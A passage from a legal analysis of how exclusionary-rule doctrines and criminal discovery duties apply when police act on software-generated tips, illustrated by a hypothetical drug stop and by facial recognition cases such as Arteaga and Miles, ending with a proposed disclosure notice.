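The second condition comes mainly from *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978). After a robbery, police stopped a car they thought was the getaway car. They found rifle shells in the locked glove compartment and a sawed-off rifle under the front passenger seat. Two passengers asked the court to exclude both, but they did not own the car and had never claimed to own the rifle or shells. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and the search had not invaded their privacy.

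The passengers had also proposed a "target" theory, under which anyone at whom police directed a search could object to it. Justice William Rehnquist rejected this, partly because judges would have to hold long hearings on whom the police had targeted. The theory is even harder to apply to software that scans everyone's records, because no one is a target until the program flags them.

An agency can exploit this rule. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working for the US tax authorities arranged for a Bahamian banker to have dinner in Miami while somebody took his briefcase and photographed the documents inside. Prosecutors used them to convict one of the bank's American customers. The trial judge found that the government had deliberately searched one man unlawfully to get evidence against others. The Supreme Court still admitted the evidence because the briefcase did not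 belong to the customer.

If the analyst had pulled the phone records of Hale's sister, who rode along on all three trips, Hale could not object. She could still challenge the traffic stop, since stopping a car restrains everyone in it, as the Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007). But the lane change would justify the stop.

### What prompted the second search

Under the independent source doctrine, courts admit evidence that police also obtained lawfully and independently of the violation. On April 6, 1983, federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston. Agents later seized both vehicles and found marijuana. Several agents then forced open the warehouse door, saw bales inside and left without touching them. About eight hours later, they returned with a warrant and seized 270 bales. Their warrant application had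 not mentioned the first entry.

In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held 4–3 that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was genuinely independent of the first. It would not be independent if what the agents saw during the first search had "prompted" them to seek the warrant, or if they had told the magistrate about it and influenced his decision. The trial judge had not found that the agents would have sought a warrant without the first search, so the Court sent the case back.

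Hale appears to satisfy this part of *Murray* easily. The deputy had no interest in her until he received the text, and the analyst sent it because of the unlawful records. A tip usually does little more than prompt police to act. This one proved nothing about drugs and gave the deputy no grounds for a stop, but without it he would not have been behind Hale's car when she changed lanes.

Prosecutors would answer that the agents in *Murray* went back to a place they had already searched, while the deputy saw Hale commit a new traffic violation. Appeals courts have also been reluctant to exclude all the evidence that follows from an unlawful lead. In *United States v. Friedland* (1971), Judge Henry Friendly refused to give a man "life-long immunity from investigation and prosecution" just because an unlawful wiretap had first aroused suspicion.

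*United States v. Smith* (1998) is a closer precedent because it began with an unlawful tip. An employee guessed a colleague's voicemail password, heard a message that suggested insider trading, and alerted federal prosecutors. The Ninth Circuit barred the recording under the wiretap statute but admitted the evidence from the long investigation that followed. Under its test, that evidence would be excluded only if the unlawful act had significantly directed investigators to it. It was not enough that they would not have started investigating without the act.

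Under that test, Hale's argument is better than Smith's. The deputy learned from the text which car to find and on which road, and he found the cocaine the same day. If an agency had sent only a name and detectives had then spent a year gathering their own evidence, the claim that this evidence was independent of the tip would be much stronger.

In *Murray*, Justice Antonin Scalia denied that the ruling would encourage police to search first and get a warrant later. An officer who did so would face the "much more onerous burden" of convincing a trial court that the unlawful entry had not affected the decision to seek the warrant. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that the officers control the relevant facts. He argued that they can leave the entry out of the application and then testify that they had always planned to apply, a claim the defense can hardly disprove. Scalia answered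 that judges need not accept implausible assurances.

Both justices were discussing a break-in that the defense knew about. If the deputy's report begins with the lane change, nobody asks what prompted him to follow Hale, and the government never has to meet the burden Scalia described. A deputy who recorded the text message would therefore put his case at more risk than a deputy who left it out.

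Concealment can also lead a judge to consider the wrong legal question. *Parallel Construction*, Carmichael's guide for defense lawyers, cites emails from Florida about rewriting police reports to hide the use of a cell-site simulator, a device that locates phones by imitating a cell tower. The reports were to call the device a "confidential source". A judge who reads that phrase will wonder whether an informant was reliable rather than whether police had searched for a phone without a warrant.

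A defendant may learn the real reason for a stop too late to make much use of it. Carmichael describes an Arizona defendant who learned only after his conviction, from records that emerged in a California federal court, that the DEA had requested his traffic stop. Under *Stone v. Powell* (1976), federal courts generally will not reopen a state conviction over a Fourth Amendment claim if the defendant had a full and fair chance to raise it in state court. A defendant could argue that concealment had denied him that chance, but he would have to do so from prison.

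### Evidence that police would have found anyway

In December 1968, a ten-year-old girl disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa. While officers were driving the suspect, Robert Williams, across the state, a detective violated his right to a lawyer by getting him to reveal where her body was. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court admitted evidence about the body because about 200 volunteers were already searching the area and would have found it anyway. To use this argument, prosecutors must show that the evidence would more likely than not have been found anyway, but not that the police acted in good faith.

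Routine computer checks fit this exception well. Farb's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule under the United States Constitution* describes a North Carolina case in which officers unlawfully searched a home and found a pawnshop receipt, which led them to the defendant's application to buy a pistol. The court admitted the pawnshop's records because officers routinely checked gun records in such cases and would have reached the shop anyway.

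Prosecutors in the phone-records case could similarly argue that roadside cameras recorded Hale's trips and that software checks every driver's route. This may be their best argument, and it gets stronger as agencies acquire more databases. It should still fail unless they can show that the cameras would have led a deputy to her on the day she was carrying cocaine, because a week later her trunk would have been empty. In *Nix* the Court wanted "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". A log showing that the camera software had already flagged her car would be an example.

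### When the link becomes too weak

Under the attenuation doctrine, courts admit evidence if its connection to the violation is remote or if some other event intervened before police found it. The leading recent case, *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), began with an anonymous tip to a police drug line in South Salt Lake about dealing at a house. Detective Douglas Fackrell watched the house on and off for about a week and saw visitors leave after a few minutes. He stopped one visitor, Edward Strieff, but lacked reasonable suspicion because he had not seen when Strieff arrived. A records check turned up a warrant for a traffic violation, so Fackrell arrested and searched him and found methamphetamine.

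The Court admitted the drugs by five votes to three. Courts consider how much time passed between the violation and the discovery, what happened in between, and how deliberate or flagrant the misconduct was. Only minutes had passed, which favored Strieff, but Justice Clarence Thomas thought the warrant outweighed this because it obliged Fackrell to make an arrest. He also saw no sign of systemic misconduct. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the warrant was hardly a surprise because Utah listed more than 180,000 misdemeanor warrants.

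Prosecutors would call Hale's lane change and her consent intervening events. The lane change is weaker than the warrant in Strieff, which existed before the stop and required an arrest. The lane change only permitted a stop, and the deputy was following Hale in the hope of seeing a reason to stop her. Her consent is a more serious obstacle to suppression because she gave it freely, although courts also ask whether the earlier constitutional violation led directly to the request for consent.

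The scale of a data pull could matter too. The National Association for Public Defense's *Utah v. Strieff* quotes the majority's warning that the result "could be different" if there were evidence of a dragnet. Software that searched the records of every phone in a region would fit that description much better than Fackrell's stop. But Hale would have to know about the whole program, as well as the text about her, to use this argument.

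### Honest and careless mistakes

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police in Burbank, California, followed up a drug tip from an informant of unproven reliability and obtained a warrant. Courts later found that the police had lacked probable cause. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence anyway because the officers had reasonably relied on the judge who signed the warrant. This good-faith exception does not apply when an officer misled the judge or relied on an obviously defective warrant.

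The Court has since extended the exception to officers who rely on a statute, a court clerk's records or a binding appellate ruling. The last extension, from *Davis v. United States* (2011), matters especially for new technology, because the first defendant to persuade a court that a practice is unlawful may still see the evidence admitted. Judges also relied on good faith to admit the abuse images in *Ackerman* and *Maher* despite finding the searches unlawful. In *Chatrie*, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that "not one iota" of the majority opinion would affect the outcome.

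*Herring v. United States* (2009) concerned an arrest based on an outdated database entry. In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring had come to the sheriff's department to collect something from his impounded truck, and asked whether Herring had any outstanding warrants. A clerk in neighboring Dale County found one in her computer, and officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. But a court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, and nobody had updated the database. The clerk discovered the mistake within 15 minutes, but by then officers had already arrested and searched Herring.

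Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-to-four majority that exclusion "has always been our last resort, not our first impulse". Courts should exclude evidence to discourage deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent police conduct, and sometimes "recurring or systemic negligence", under the test reprinted in Indiana Courts (2009). One clerk's isolated mistake did not meet that test. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned in dissent that innocent people would suffer most, because the same errors could lead police to arrest and search them on the street.

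If a plate reader alerts officers to a recovered car that is still on the stolen list, the error would normally fall under *Herring*, and anything the officers found could be used as evidence. The phone records are different because the analyst acted deliberately. Before *Chatrie*, he could have cited appellate rulings in some parts of the country that demanding such records was not a search. That excuse is much weaker after the June 2026 decision. The deputy did nothing wrong, but under *Herring* courts must consider everyone involved, so his innocence should not excuse the analyst.

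It is harder to say whether the exclusionary rule applies to a private vendor's error. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the Supreme Court declined to exclude evidence over a court clerk's mistake, partly because clerks have no stake in convictions and exclusion would not change how they work. A company that sells alerts to police does have a stake, because it would lose customers if judges regularly excluded evidence over its errors. Exclusion might therefore deter a vendor more than it deters a clerk.

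### Leaving the tip out of a warrant application

When police do seek a warrant, the accused can challenge the truth of what they told the judge. In March 1976, detectives investigating a rape in Dover, Delaware, swore that they had personally spoken to two men at the youth center where Jerome Franks worked. According to the detectives, the men described his usual clothes, which matched the attacker's. Franks's lawyer said both men would testify that the detectives had never interviewed them, but the state courts refused to hear their testimony.

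The Supreme Court overturned that refusal in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). A defendant gets a hearing if he makes a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and if the application would lack probable cause without it. He must identify the false statement and offer proof, such as sworn witness statements. If he proves his claim at the hearing, the court must throw out the warrant and exclude what police found. *Franks* also indicates that police cannot get around the rule by passing a deliberate lie through a colleague who believes it.

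Federal appeals courts have extended *Franks* to omissions. A judge asks whether the application would still show probable cause if it included the missing fact. In *United States v. Colkley* (1990), an FBI agent did not mention that witnesses had failed to pick the suspect out of a set of photos. The Fourth Circuit upheld the warrant because the other evidence was still enough for probable cause.

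Leaving out a tip is usually immaterial under this test, because adding "a federal agency also suspects this person" would strengthen the warrant application. An omission matters when the missing fact would weaken the application. Suppose a detective swears that software identified a suspect but leaves out that the software ranked nine other people higher, or that most of its flags are wrong. A judge who knew this might refuse the warrant. The preliminary showing is the hard part for the defense, because a lawyer must offer proof about an omission before getting the hearing that might reveal it.

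If the tip came from an unlawful search, the omission raises the *Murray* question instead. *Inevitable Discovery Independent Source*, a manual from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, advises California officers who apply for a warrant after an earlier search to tell the judge about that search, "whether it was legal or illegal". That is good advice, but the manual presents it as a matter of ethics, and in *Murray* the agents' silence did not by itself invalidate the warrant. *Franks* does not help Hale, because the deputy searched her trunk with her consent and nobody applied for a warrant.

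### Proposals to extend the rule

In *Evidence Laundering in a Post-Herring World*, Levine, Turner and Wright (2016) argue that courts disregard one officer's constitutional mistake when a second officer develops the evidence and passes it to prosecutors. They blame judges for examining individual officers or single incidents when modern policing depends on teamwork. Their account closely fits AI-generated tips, where an agency runs the software, an analyst reads the result and a deputy makes the stop. A judge who looks only at the deputy will miss any mistake the others made.

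In *Policing Criminal Justice Data* (2016), Andrew Guthrie Ferguson and Wayne Logan find that people harmed by errors in police databases have few remedies. In *The Exclusionary Rule in the Age of Blue Data* (2019), Ferguson proposes using the data that police technology collects about officers to prove the "recurring or systemic negligence" that *Herring* mentions. Altman and Goldberg call that phrase an exception to the exception in *The Systemic-Failure Doctrine* (2023). If a count showed that a department had ignored hundreds of false plate alerts, the department could no longer describe the next one as isolated.

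Two other proposals concern concealment. In *Laundering Police Lies*, Gershowitz and Lewis (2023) argue that judges should be more alert to police dishonesty and readier to reverse convictions that rest on it. In the mid-twentieth century, federal courts accepted evidence that state police had seized unlawfully, except when federal agents had secretly taken part. Logan (2023) would revive that inquiry, so that judges look for hidden involvement by their own government's agents in another government's investigation. A similar inquiry would suit a stop by a county deputy acting on a text from a federal agent.

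One argument against extending the rule is that every exclusion keeps reliable evidence from a jury. In Hale's case, it might free a woman who was carrying two kilograms of cocaine. Akhil Amar argues in *Fourth Amendment First Principles* (1994) that exclusion rewards people in proportion to their guilt and gives nothing to an innocent person whom police searched without finding anything. Alek Schott, the Texas driver whose truck deputies searched for nearly 40 minutes, had no evidence to exclude and had to sue instead.

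Ginsburg answered that exclusion protects innocent people indirectly, by making police more careful with everyone. She also doubted that lawsuits could replace exclusion, since most violations come from zeal rather than malice, and officers are rarely liable for overzealous ones. Her argument depends on whether exclusion changes what police do.

### What is known about deterrence

Studies of whether the exclusionary rule changes police behavior are old, and their results are mixed. In *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (1970), Dallin Oaks compared police activity in Cincinnati before and after *Mapp* and found no clear change, though he did not think the data settled the matter. Myron Orfield (1987) interviewed 26 narcotics officers in Chicago, who said that losing evidence in court had taught them the law and led them to seek more warrants. The officers had an obvious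 reason to describe themselves as law-abiding, but they also explained how their unit had changed its procedures.

Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin (2003) compared states that *Mapp* forced to adopt the rule with states that already had it. They estimated that the change increased several kinds of crime, including burglary by about 6 percent. Opponents of the rule cite this as evidence against it. If the estimate is right, it also suggests that police searched less, because a rule they ignored could hardly have affected crime. Both conclusions are uncertain because many other things changed in the 1960s.

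Prosecutors appear to lose only a small share of cases directly because of the exclusionary rule. A review by Thomas Davies (1983), which the Court cited in *Leon*, estimated the loss at 0.6 to 2.35 percent of felony arrests and 2.8 to 7.1 percent of drug arrests. Justice Byron White pointed out that small percentages can still mean a large number of freed felons.

None of these studies covers tips, where deterrence is probably weakest. The officers Orfield studied changed their behavior because they learned why a judge had excluded their evidence. An analyst whose text never appears in the file doesn't learn this, and may work for an agency that does not care whether a county wins its case.

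Excluding evidence just because a flag was unreliable therefore seems a poor remedy. It would free people like Hale, who was correctly flagged, and do nothing for the many people such software flags wrongly. Courts have better reason to act against deliberate concealment, which is the kind of conduct that exclusion can deter under *Herring*. A court could presume that a hidden tip came from an unlawful search and prompted the stop, and let prosecutors rebut this by revealing the tip's origin. If the tip was lawful, they would lose only the secrecy of its source.

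### Canada's balancing test

Canadian courts apply a different test, set out in section 24(2) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A judge must exclude evidence obtained in a way that infringed a Charter right if admitting it "would bring the administration of justice into disrepute". In *R. v. Grant* (2009), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the seriousness of the police misconduct, its effect on the accused and society's interest in a trial on all the evidence. Toronto officers had unlawfully detained Donnohue Grant, who then told them he had a gun. The Court admitted the gun, largely because the officers' mistake about the law was understandable.

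The Court reached the opposite result the same day in *R. v. Harrison*. In 2004 an Ontario officer moved to stop an SUV because it had no front license plate, then realized that it came from Alberta, where cars do not need one. He stopped it anyway, searched it and found 35 kilograms of cocaine. The Court excluded the drugs. It considered the stop a serious violation and also counted the officer's misleading testimony against the prosecution.

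As in *Rakas*, the accused in Canada must show a breach of their own rights. But Canadian law does not require a strict causal link between the breach and the evidence. Under *R. v. Strachan* (1988), a judge can consider a violation that was part of the same chain of events as the discovery of the evidence. An Ontario judge hearing Hale's case would not have to decide whether the lane change broke the connection with the phone records. She could treat the data pull, the text and the stop as one sequence, then weigh the intrusion into a month of Hale's movements against the two kilograms of cocaine. A misleading account from the deputy would count in Hale's favor, but only if the court knew about the text.

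## Telling the accused about the flag

Anna Hale's lawyer cannot challenge the analyst's text message unless somebody reveals it. Three main duties might require American prosecutors to do so: a constitutional duty to disclose favorable evidence, a federal rule on sharing documents, and a statute on unlawful surveillance. But when nobody uses a tip at trial, sometimes none of these duties applies.

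### What prosecutors must already disclose

John Brady admitted taking part in a 1958 robbery in Maryland but said his companion had killed the victim. Prosecutors kept from Brady's lawyer a statement in which the companion confessed to the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favorable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The duty includes evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors must also find out what police and others working on the case know.

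The text about Hale is not obviously favorable to her, since it said that an agency suspected her, and she was in fact carrying cocaine. It would help her at trial if the deputy testified that he had come across her car on routine patrol. Otherwise she would mainly want it for a suppression motion, and courts disagree about whether *Brady* covers evidence useful only for that. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Gamez-Orduño* (2000) that withholding material evidence violates due process whether it would have helped at trial or on a motion to suppress. The D.C. Circuit doubted this in *United States v. Bowie* (1999), because a suppression hearing does not decide guilt or punishment.

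The D.C. Circuit's doubt is reasonable if *Brady* is meant to keep courts from convicting innocent people, because excluding real cocaine does not protect an innocent person. But the cocaine is almost the whole case against Hale, so the ruling on her motion would in practice decide the verdict. Even where *Brady* applies, the defendant may get the evidence too late. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can accept a guilty plea without first disclosing evidence that undermines their witnesses, and most convicted defendants plead guilty.

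Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 applies whether or not a document favors the defense. If the defendant asks, prosecutors must hand over her recorded statements and let her inspect documents and objects that are "material to preparing the defense", that they plan to use in their main case at trial, or that came from her. A chatbot user whom a company reported can therefore usually get her own messages from the government. She might not get the classifier's score, because the rule covers only what the government has. The rule also exempts most internal documents that agents write while investigating, and prosecutors could argue that the analyst's text is one.

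Courts also disagree about whether preparing a defense under Rule 16 includes preparing a suppression motion. The most helpful precedent for Hale is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Soto-Zuniga* (2016). A driver arrested at a Border Patrol checkpoint in California asked for the checkpoint's search and arrest statistics. He hoped to show that agents ran it mainly to look for drugs, which would have made it unconstitutional. The court held that Rule 16 entitled him to records bearing on whether a search or seizure was lawful. A flagged driver could use the same argument to ask how often travel-pattern flags have led agents to contraband.

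Of the three, only the surveillance statute, 18 U.S.C. 3504, requires the government to "affirm or deny" that an unlawful act occurred when a defendant in a federal proceeding claims that evidence came from it. But the statute covers only the unlawful use of devices that can intercept communications. A roadside camera that photographs plates is not such a device, and an analyst who demands stored location records from an app company does not use one. Courts also generally want some basis for the claim before they require an answer. The statute would not help Hale if a county prosecutor charged her in state court.

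### How prosecutors answer the question

Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) reports that prosecutors rarely give a direct answer when defense lawyers ask whether a secret source lies behind a federal case. In Texas, a smoke shop owner was charged with selling synthetic marijuana after the FBI first looked at him in a terrorism investigation. His lawyer pointed out that the government's voluminous files did not show how the case began. Prosecutors called the lawyer's request a "speculative fishing expedition" without saying whether secret surveillance had taken place. In a New York case, prosecutors replied that the National Security Agency was not part of the prosecution team, so they did not have to disclose anything it held.

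A lawyer who hears such answers needs some evidence that a tip existed before she can get more. Carmichael suggests looking for vague phrases in police reports, such as "investigation revealed" or "defendant was located", which can hide a missing step. Hale's file would contain no such phrase, because the lane change explains the stop.

Prosecutors fairly object that if every defendant could make them check with every intelligence agency, they would spend a great deal of time finding nothing. Robert Litt, formerly the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, told Human Rights Watch that a defendant should first have to show that intelligence surveillance may have played a part. But a court can limit the inquiry. In a case against alleged members of the activist network Anonymous, Judge Liam O'Grady told prosecutors that they were "acting like this is climbing Mount Everest",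 and they agreed to ask the agencies about one specific matter. In Hale's case, the prosecutor would only have to ask the deputy whether anyone had told him to look for her car.

Some prosecutors think they have nothing to disclose because a second, lawful investigation cures any problem with the first. At a 2013 hearing in California, Judge Elizabeth Laporte said she would be concerned if police had conducted a legal search only because of what they had learned from an illegal one. The prosecutor replied, "I don't have any concern about that", and cited the independent source doctrine. Under *Murray v. United States*, the trial judge decides whether the second search was independent, and cannot do so without knowing about the first.

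Disclosure can change the outcome of a case. The Arizona defendant who learned after his conviction that the DEA had requested his traffic stop also had a strong claim about how agents had followed him, because they had put a tracking device on his rental car without a warrant. In 2014, the state judge overturned his conviction and rejected the prosecution's argument that an improper windshield attachment was an independent reason for the stop.

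### Reasons for withholding

The oldest reason for secrecy is to protect informants. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), Albert Roviaro rode in an informant's car to collect a package of heroin, and the government later refused to name the informant. The Supreme Court accepted that the government may generally withhold informants' names, because people will not report crimes if they fear reprisals. But it told judges to balance the public interest in keeping information coming to the police against the defendant's need to prepare a defense. It overturned Roviaro's conviction because the informant had been the only other participant and might have been an important witness. Courts are much less willing to identify someone who merely gave police a tip.

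A related privilege protects police methods. In *United States v. Van Horn* (1986), the Eleventh Circuit extended the reasoning of *Roviaro* to the type and location of hidden microphones. The argument for this privilege is strong, because revealing how a system works may ruin it for thousands of investigations, whereas naming an informant may end only that person's usefulness. Courts still consider what the defense needs. In *United States v. Pirosko* (2015), the Sixth Circuit let the government withhold software for finding abuse images on file-sharing networks because the defendant had shown no sign of an error. But in *United States v. Budziak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the defendant because he had explained how similar software was relevant to his defense.

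Vendors also claim that their code is a trade secret. A company that has spent years developing a program may reasonably fear that a competitor will copy it, and might stop selling to police if any defendant could publish the code. But a judge can let a defense expert examine the code under an order not to share it, as courts do in commercial lawsuits. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that such orders are enough to protect vendors, and that criminal courts should not recognize a special privilege for trade secrets.

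Some vendors and agencies go further and make police sign non-disclosure agreements. Hale never agreed to the contract, and it is hard to see why two other parties should be able to sign away her right to a fair hearing, even if the department might not get a useful tool otherwise. A Maryland appeals court raised a similar objection in *State v. Andrews* (2016), after Baltimore police had hidden their use of a phone-tracking device under an agreement with the FBI. The court said the agreement kept judges from learning what they needed to rule on the search.

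Most of the reasons for keeping a human informant's identity secret do not apply to software. It can't be threatened, and it will keep producing flags after a court has named it. The people who work with it may still need protection, though. A company employee who reports a violent user has good reason to fear him, and companies might make fewer voluntary referrals if their reviewers had to testify. A judge can withhold an employee's name, a camera's location or the details of an algorithm without hiding the flag. Even for human informants, *Roviaro* does not protect the content of a message that would not reveal who sent it. The police who called a phone tracker a "confidential source" were therefore claiming more secrecy for it than the law gives a human informant.

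### Francisco Arteaga's thirteen requests

On the day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with his pistol. A state investigator ran a still from the store's video through facial recognition software and found no match. He offered to try again with a better image, but detectives instead sent the footage to New York City police, who returned Francisco Arteaga's photo as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him out of photo arrays, although one of them had not been in the store during the robbery.

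*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey Appellate Division decision, lists thirteen items that Arteaga's lawyer requested from prosecutors. They included the software's name, version, source code and error rates, every edited copy of the image, the full list of candidates with their scores, details of the photo database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. Prosecutors supplied only the matched photo with its score and the candidate list. The trial judge refused to order the rest because, she reasoned, New York police held the information and the software had produced "nothing more than a photograph" for detectives to show the witnesses.

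The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023. It treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team, because they had run the search at New Jersey's request. The judges thought the information might help Arteaga challenge the witnesses and the investigation, or show that somebody else was guilty. They noted that if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses would have had no photo of the actual robber to choose. But the court refused to exclude the identifications.

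Prosecutors had told the appeals court that Arteaga should subpoena the information himself, but not that they were unable to get it. After losing, they said they could not provide it, largely because another state's police had made the match, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Arteaga, who had by then been in jail for almost four years, pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to comply and telling defense lawyers to issue their own subpoenas. The ruling did help at least one man, who told Arteaga in a courthouse cell that he was going home because of it.

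The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in June 2026, in the case of Tybear Miles, who faced a murder charge over a shooting in Jersey City. An informant had watched street video and identified one of the men in it as "Fat Daddy", and police ran that man's Instagram picture through facial recognition software. One search ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, while another put five pictures of him at the top. Prosecutors called the software an "investigatory tool" and said they would not use it at trial. The State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion* argued that the informant would have led police to Miles's relatives and acquaintances anyway.

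Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court that prosecutors must identify the software they used and show how they used it. This includes the version, the operator, performance measures, the image police searched with, and the resulting matches. He wrote that this information will be the minimum for a fair trial "in most cases". But the court found that the trial judge should not have automatically ordered all thirteen items from *Arteaga*. If the state shows that an item, such as source code, is proprietary, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for it. Miles's lawyer had conceded that he did not know whether the code would help.

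That division is sensible because a lawyer can use a candidate list immediately, whereas source code is of little use without an expert and a theory of what went wrong. Even the state's attorney general accepted that disclosing basic information was prudent. But the ruling left the penalty for failing to comply to the trial judge, and that problem ended Arteaga's challenge.

*Miles* would give Hale only limited help, even in New Jersey. The court's reasons mostly concern identity, because software may have led police to the wrong man in a video. Identity is not an issue in Hale's case, since nobody disputes that the cocaine was in her trunk. Her lawyer would have to rely on the more general argument that the flag helps the defense challenge the investigation, particularly the deputy's account of why he was following her.

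### State disclosure laws

Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* describes police obscuring their use of facial recognition so that defendants could not contest the results. Several states have passed laws to address this.

| State | Who must disclose | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, since 2021 | State and local agencies, to the defendant | Use of facial recognition on that defendant, "in a timely manner prior to trial" |
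| Colorado, since 2022 | Agencies, to the defendant | Much the same as in Washington |
| Maryland, since October 2024 | Prosecutors, to the defense | The systems used, the databases searched, and the results that led to further investigation |
| Utah, since 2021 | Police, to the prosecutor | Whether they used facial recognition, and how |
| California, since January 2026 | Police, in their own reports | That AI wrote all or part of the report, and which program they used |

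Maryland's law is the most useful to a defense lawyer. Of these laws, only Utah's makes police tell the prosecutor. Combining the two would be better than either alone. The deadline in Washington and Colorado allows disclosure just before trial, which is too late for a defendant who pleaded guilty months earlier.

None of these laws would require police to disclose the flag on Hale's car. Four cover only facial recognition, and California's covers report writing. If a California deputy used a chatbot to describe Hale's lane change, he would have to say so in his report, but he would not have to mention the software that had flagged her car. A better statute would cover any automated system that singles out a person, vehicle or account for police attention.

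### Why a rule on machine evidence misses tips

Federal courts have considered a rule for AI evidence, but it would not cover tips either. The original wording, reprinted in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would hold "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. Without such a rule, a party could avoid those standards by having a technician read out a program's answer without knowing how the program works.

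The proposal has stalled. In May the committee revised it but decided to consult technology experts before going further, according to Judge Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to discuss whether it needs a rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

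Draft Rule 707's title limits it to AI evidence "Presented at Trial Without an Expert". Nobody presents the flag in Hale's case, so the rule would not require anyone to prove that it was reliable or give her notice of it. The rule would also make little difference if prosecutors openly relied on a flag to justify a stop, because judges deciding whether to admit evidence are not bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege. At a suppression hearing, the government could therefore claim a privilege to keep its source secret without having to show under Rule 707 that the source was accurate.

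A strict rule for tr
ials could make AI tips more attractive, because a prosecutor who expects trouble proving that a program works can use it to find the suspect and leave it out of the trial. This suggests that courts need a separate disclosure rule for investigations. It isn't a reason to oppose Rule 707, since unreliable evidence can do great harm in front of a jury.

### What a useful notice would contain

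A notice to Hale's lawyer would not have to be long. With invented details, it might contain:

- **The flag and the tip:** On May 6, software marked Hale's car because of its route, and an analyst sent the attached text message to a deputy.
- **Source and time:** The name of the federal agency, with the flag at 1:05 p.m. and the text at 1:40 p.m.
- **System:** The program's name, vendor and version, and the databases it searched.
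- **Score and threshold:** The car scored 81, and the program flags any car that scores above 75.
- **Human review:** The analyst's role and training, what the analyst checked, and whether the program's output was the only reason for the tip.
- **Known error rates:** Officers stopped 2,000 cars after such flags in the previous year and found contraband in 160 of them.

The times would let Hale's lawyer compare the text with the deputy's video and ask when the deputy started looking for the car. The names of the databases might reveal a search that needed a warrant. The version matters because an expert who tested a later one could miss a fault that had since been fixed. For facial recognition, the notice should also include the other candidates, since one of them may be the culprit.

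The error rate should come from actual stops if possible, because a low false positive rate does not mean that most flags are correct. The agency should also explain how it counted errors. If nobody has measured the error rate, the agency should say so in the notice, and a lawyer could use that to argue that the flag could not justify a stop. The notice should also explain the score, because a judge or juror might take 81 to mean an 81 percent chance of guilt when it may only show how one car's route ranks against others.

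### How much to reveal, and to whom

Courts could require full disclosure of the system, have a judge examine it privately, or tell the defense only that a flag existed.

| | What offenders could learn | What a defense lawyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | How to avoid the system, if the details leak | Have an expert test the software and look for errors or bias |
| Private review by a judge | Almost nothing | Suggest questions, but not see the answers |
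| Bare notice | That police use such a system | Question the officer, look for an unlawful search and ask for more |

Full disclosure is the best way to find a hidden fault, but it is expensive and most defendants could not use it. A public defender with a hundred cases is unlikely to have an expert who can read source code. Full disclosure also carries the greatest risk of showing smugglers how to avoid a flag. A protective order reduces that risk, but the defense team will still know what it has seen.

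Private review by a judge protects secrets, but a judge who hears only from the government may not notice what is missing. In *Alderman v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court required the government to give defendants its records of unlawful surveillance without a judge first screening them for relevance, because a remark that seemed innocent to the judge might mean a great deal to someone who knew the facts. A judge who saw three trips on a map would not know, for example, that Hale had been visiting a sick relative or that someone else had driven her car on one of them.

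A notice reading only "software flagged this vehicle" gives offenders very little that they could not already read in the news. It would still have changed Hale's case more than any detail about the algorithm, because her lawyer could have asked the deputy under oath why he was following her. But defense lawyers would have to fight for any further disclosure, and many defendants will plead guilty before that is resolved.

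Courts should therefore require the fuller notice described above before any plea in every case where a flag contributed to a stop, search or arrest. If an agency objects to revealing an item, such as the threshold, a judge could examine it privately and order a summary. Agencies should not have to disclose source code until the defense can explain why it matters, as in *Miles*. This approach would resemble the German rule that police may hide a stop's purpose at the roadside but not in the case file.

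The main objection to a notice rule is that it might free some guilty people, because some agencies would rather drop a case than disclose even this much. One DEA training document called dismissal "the last resort" for protecting information behind a staged traffic stop. But dismissals already happen when a persistent lawyer asks the right questions, so the present system favors defendants whose lawyers suspect a tip. With a routine notice, agencies would have to decide before they sent a tip whether the case was worth disclosing the tip.

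## Logs, audits and public reporting

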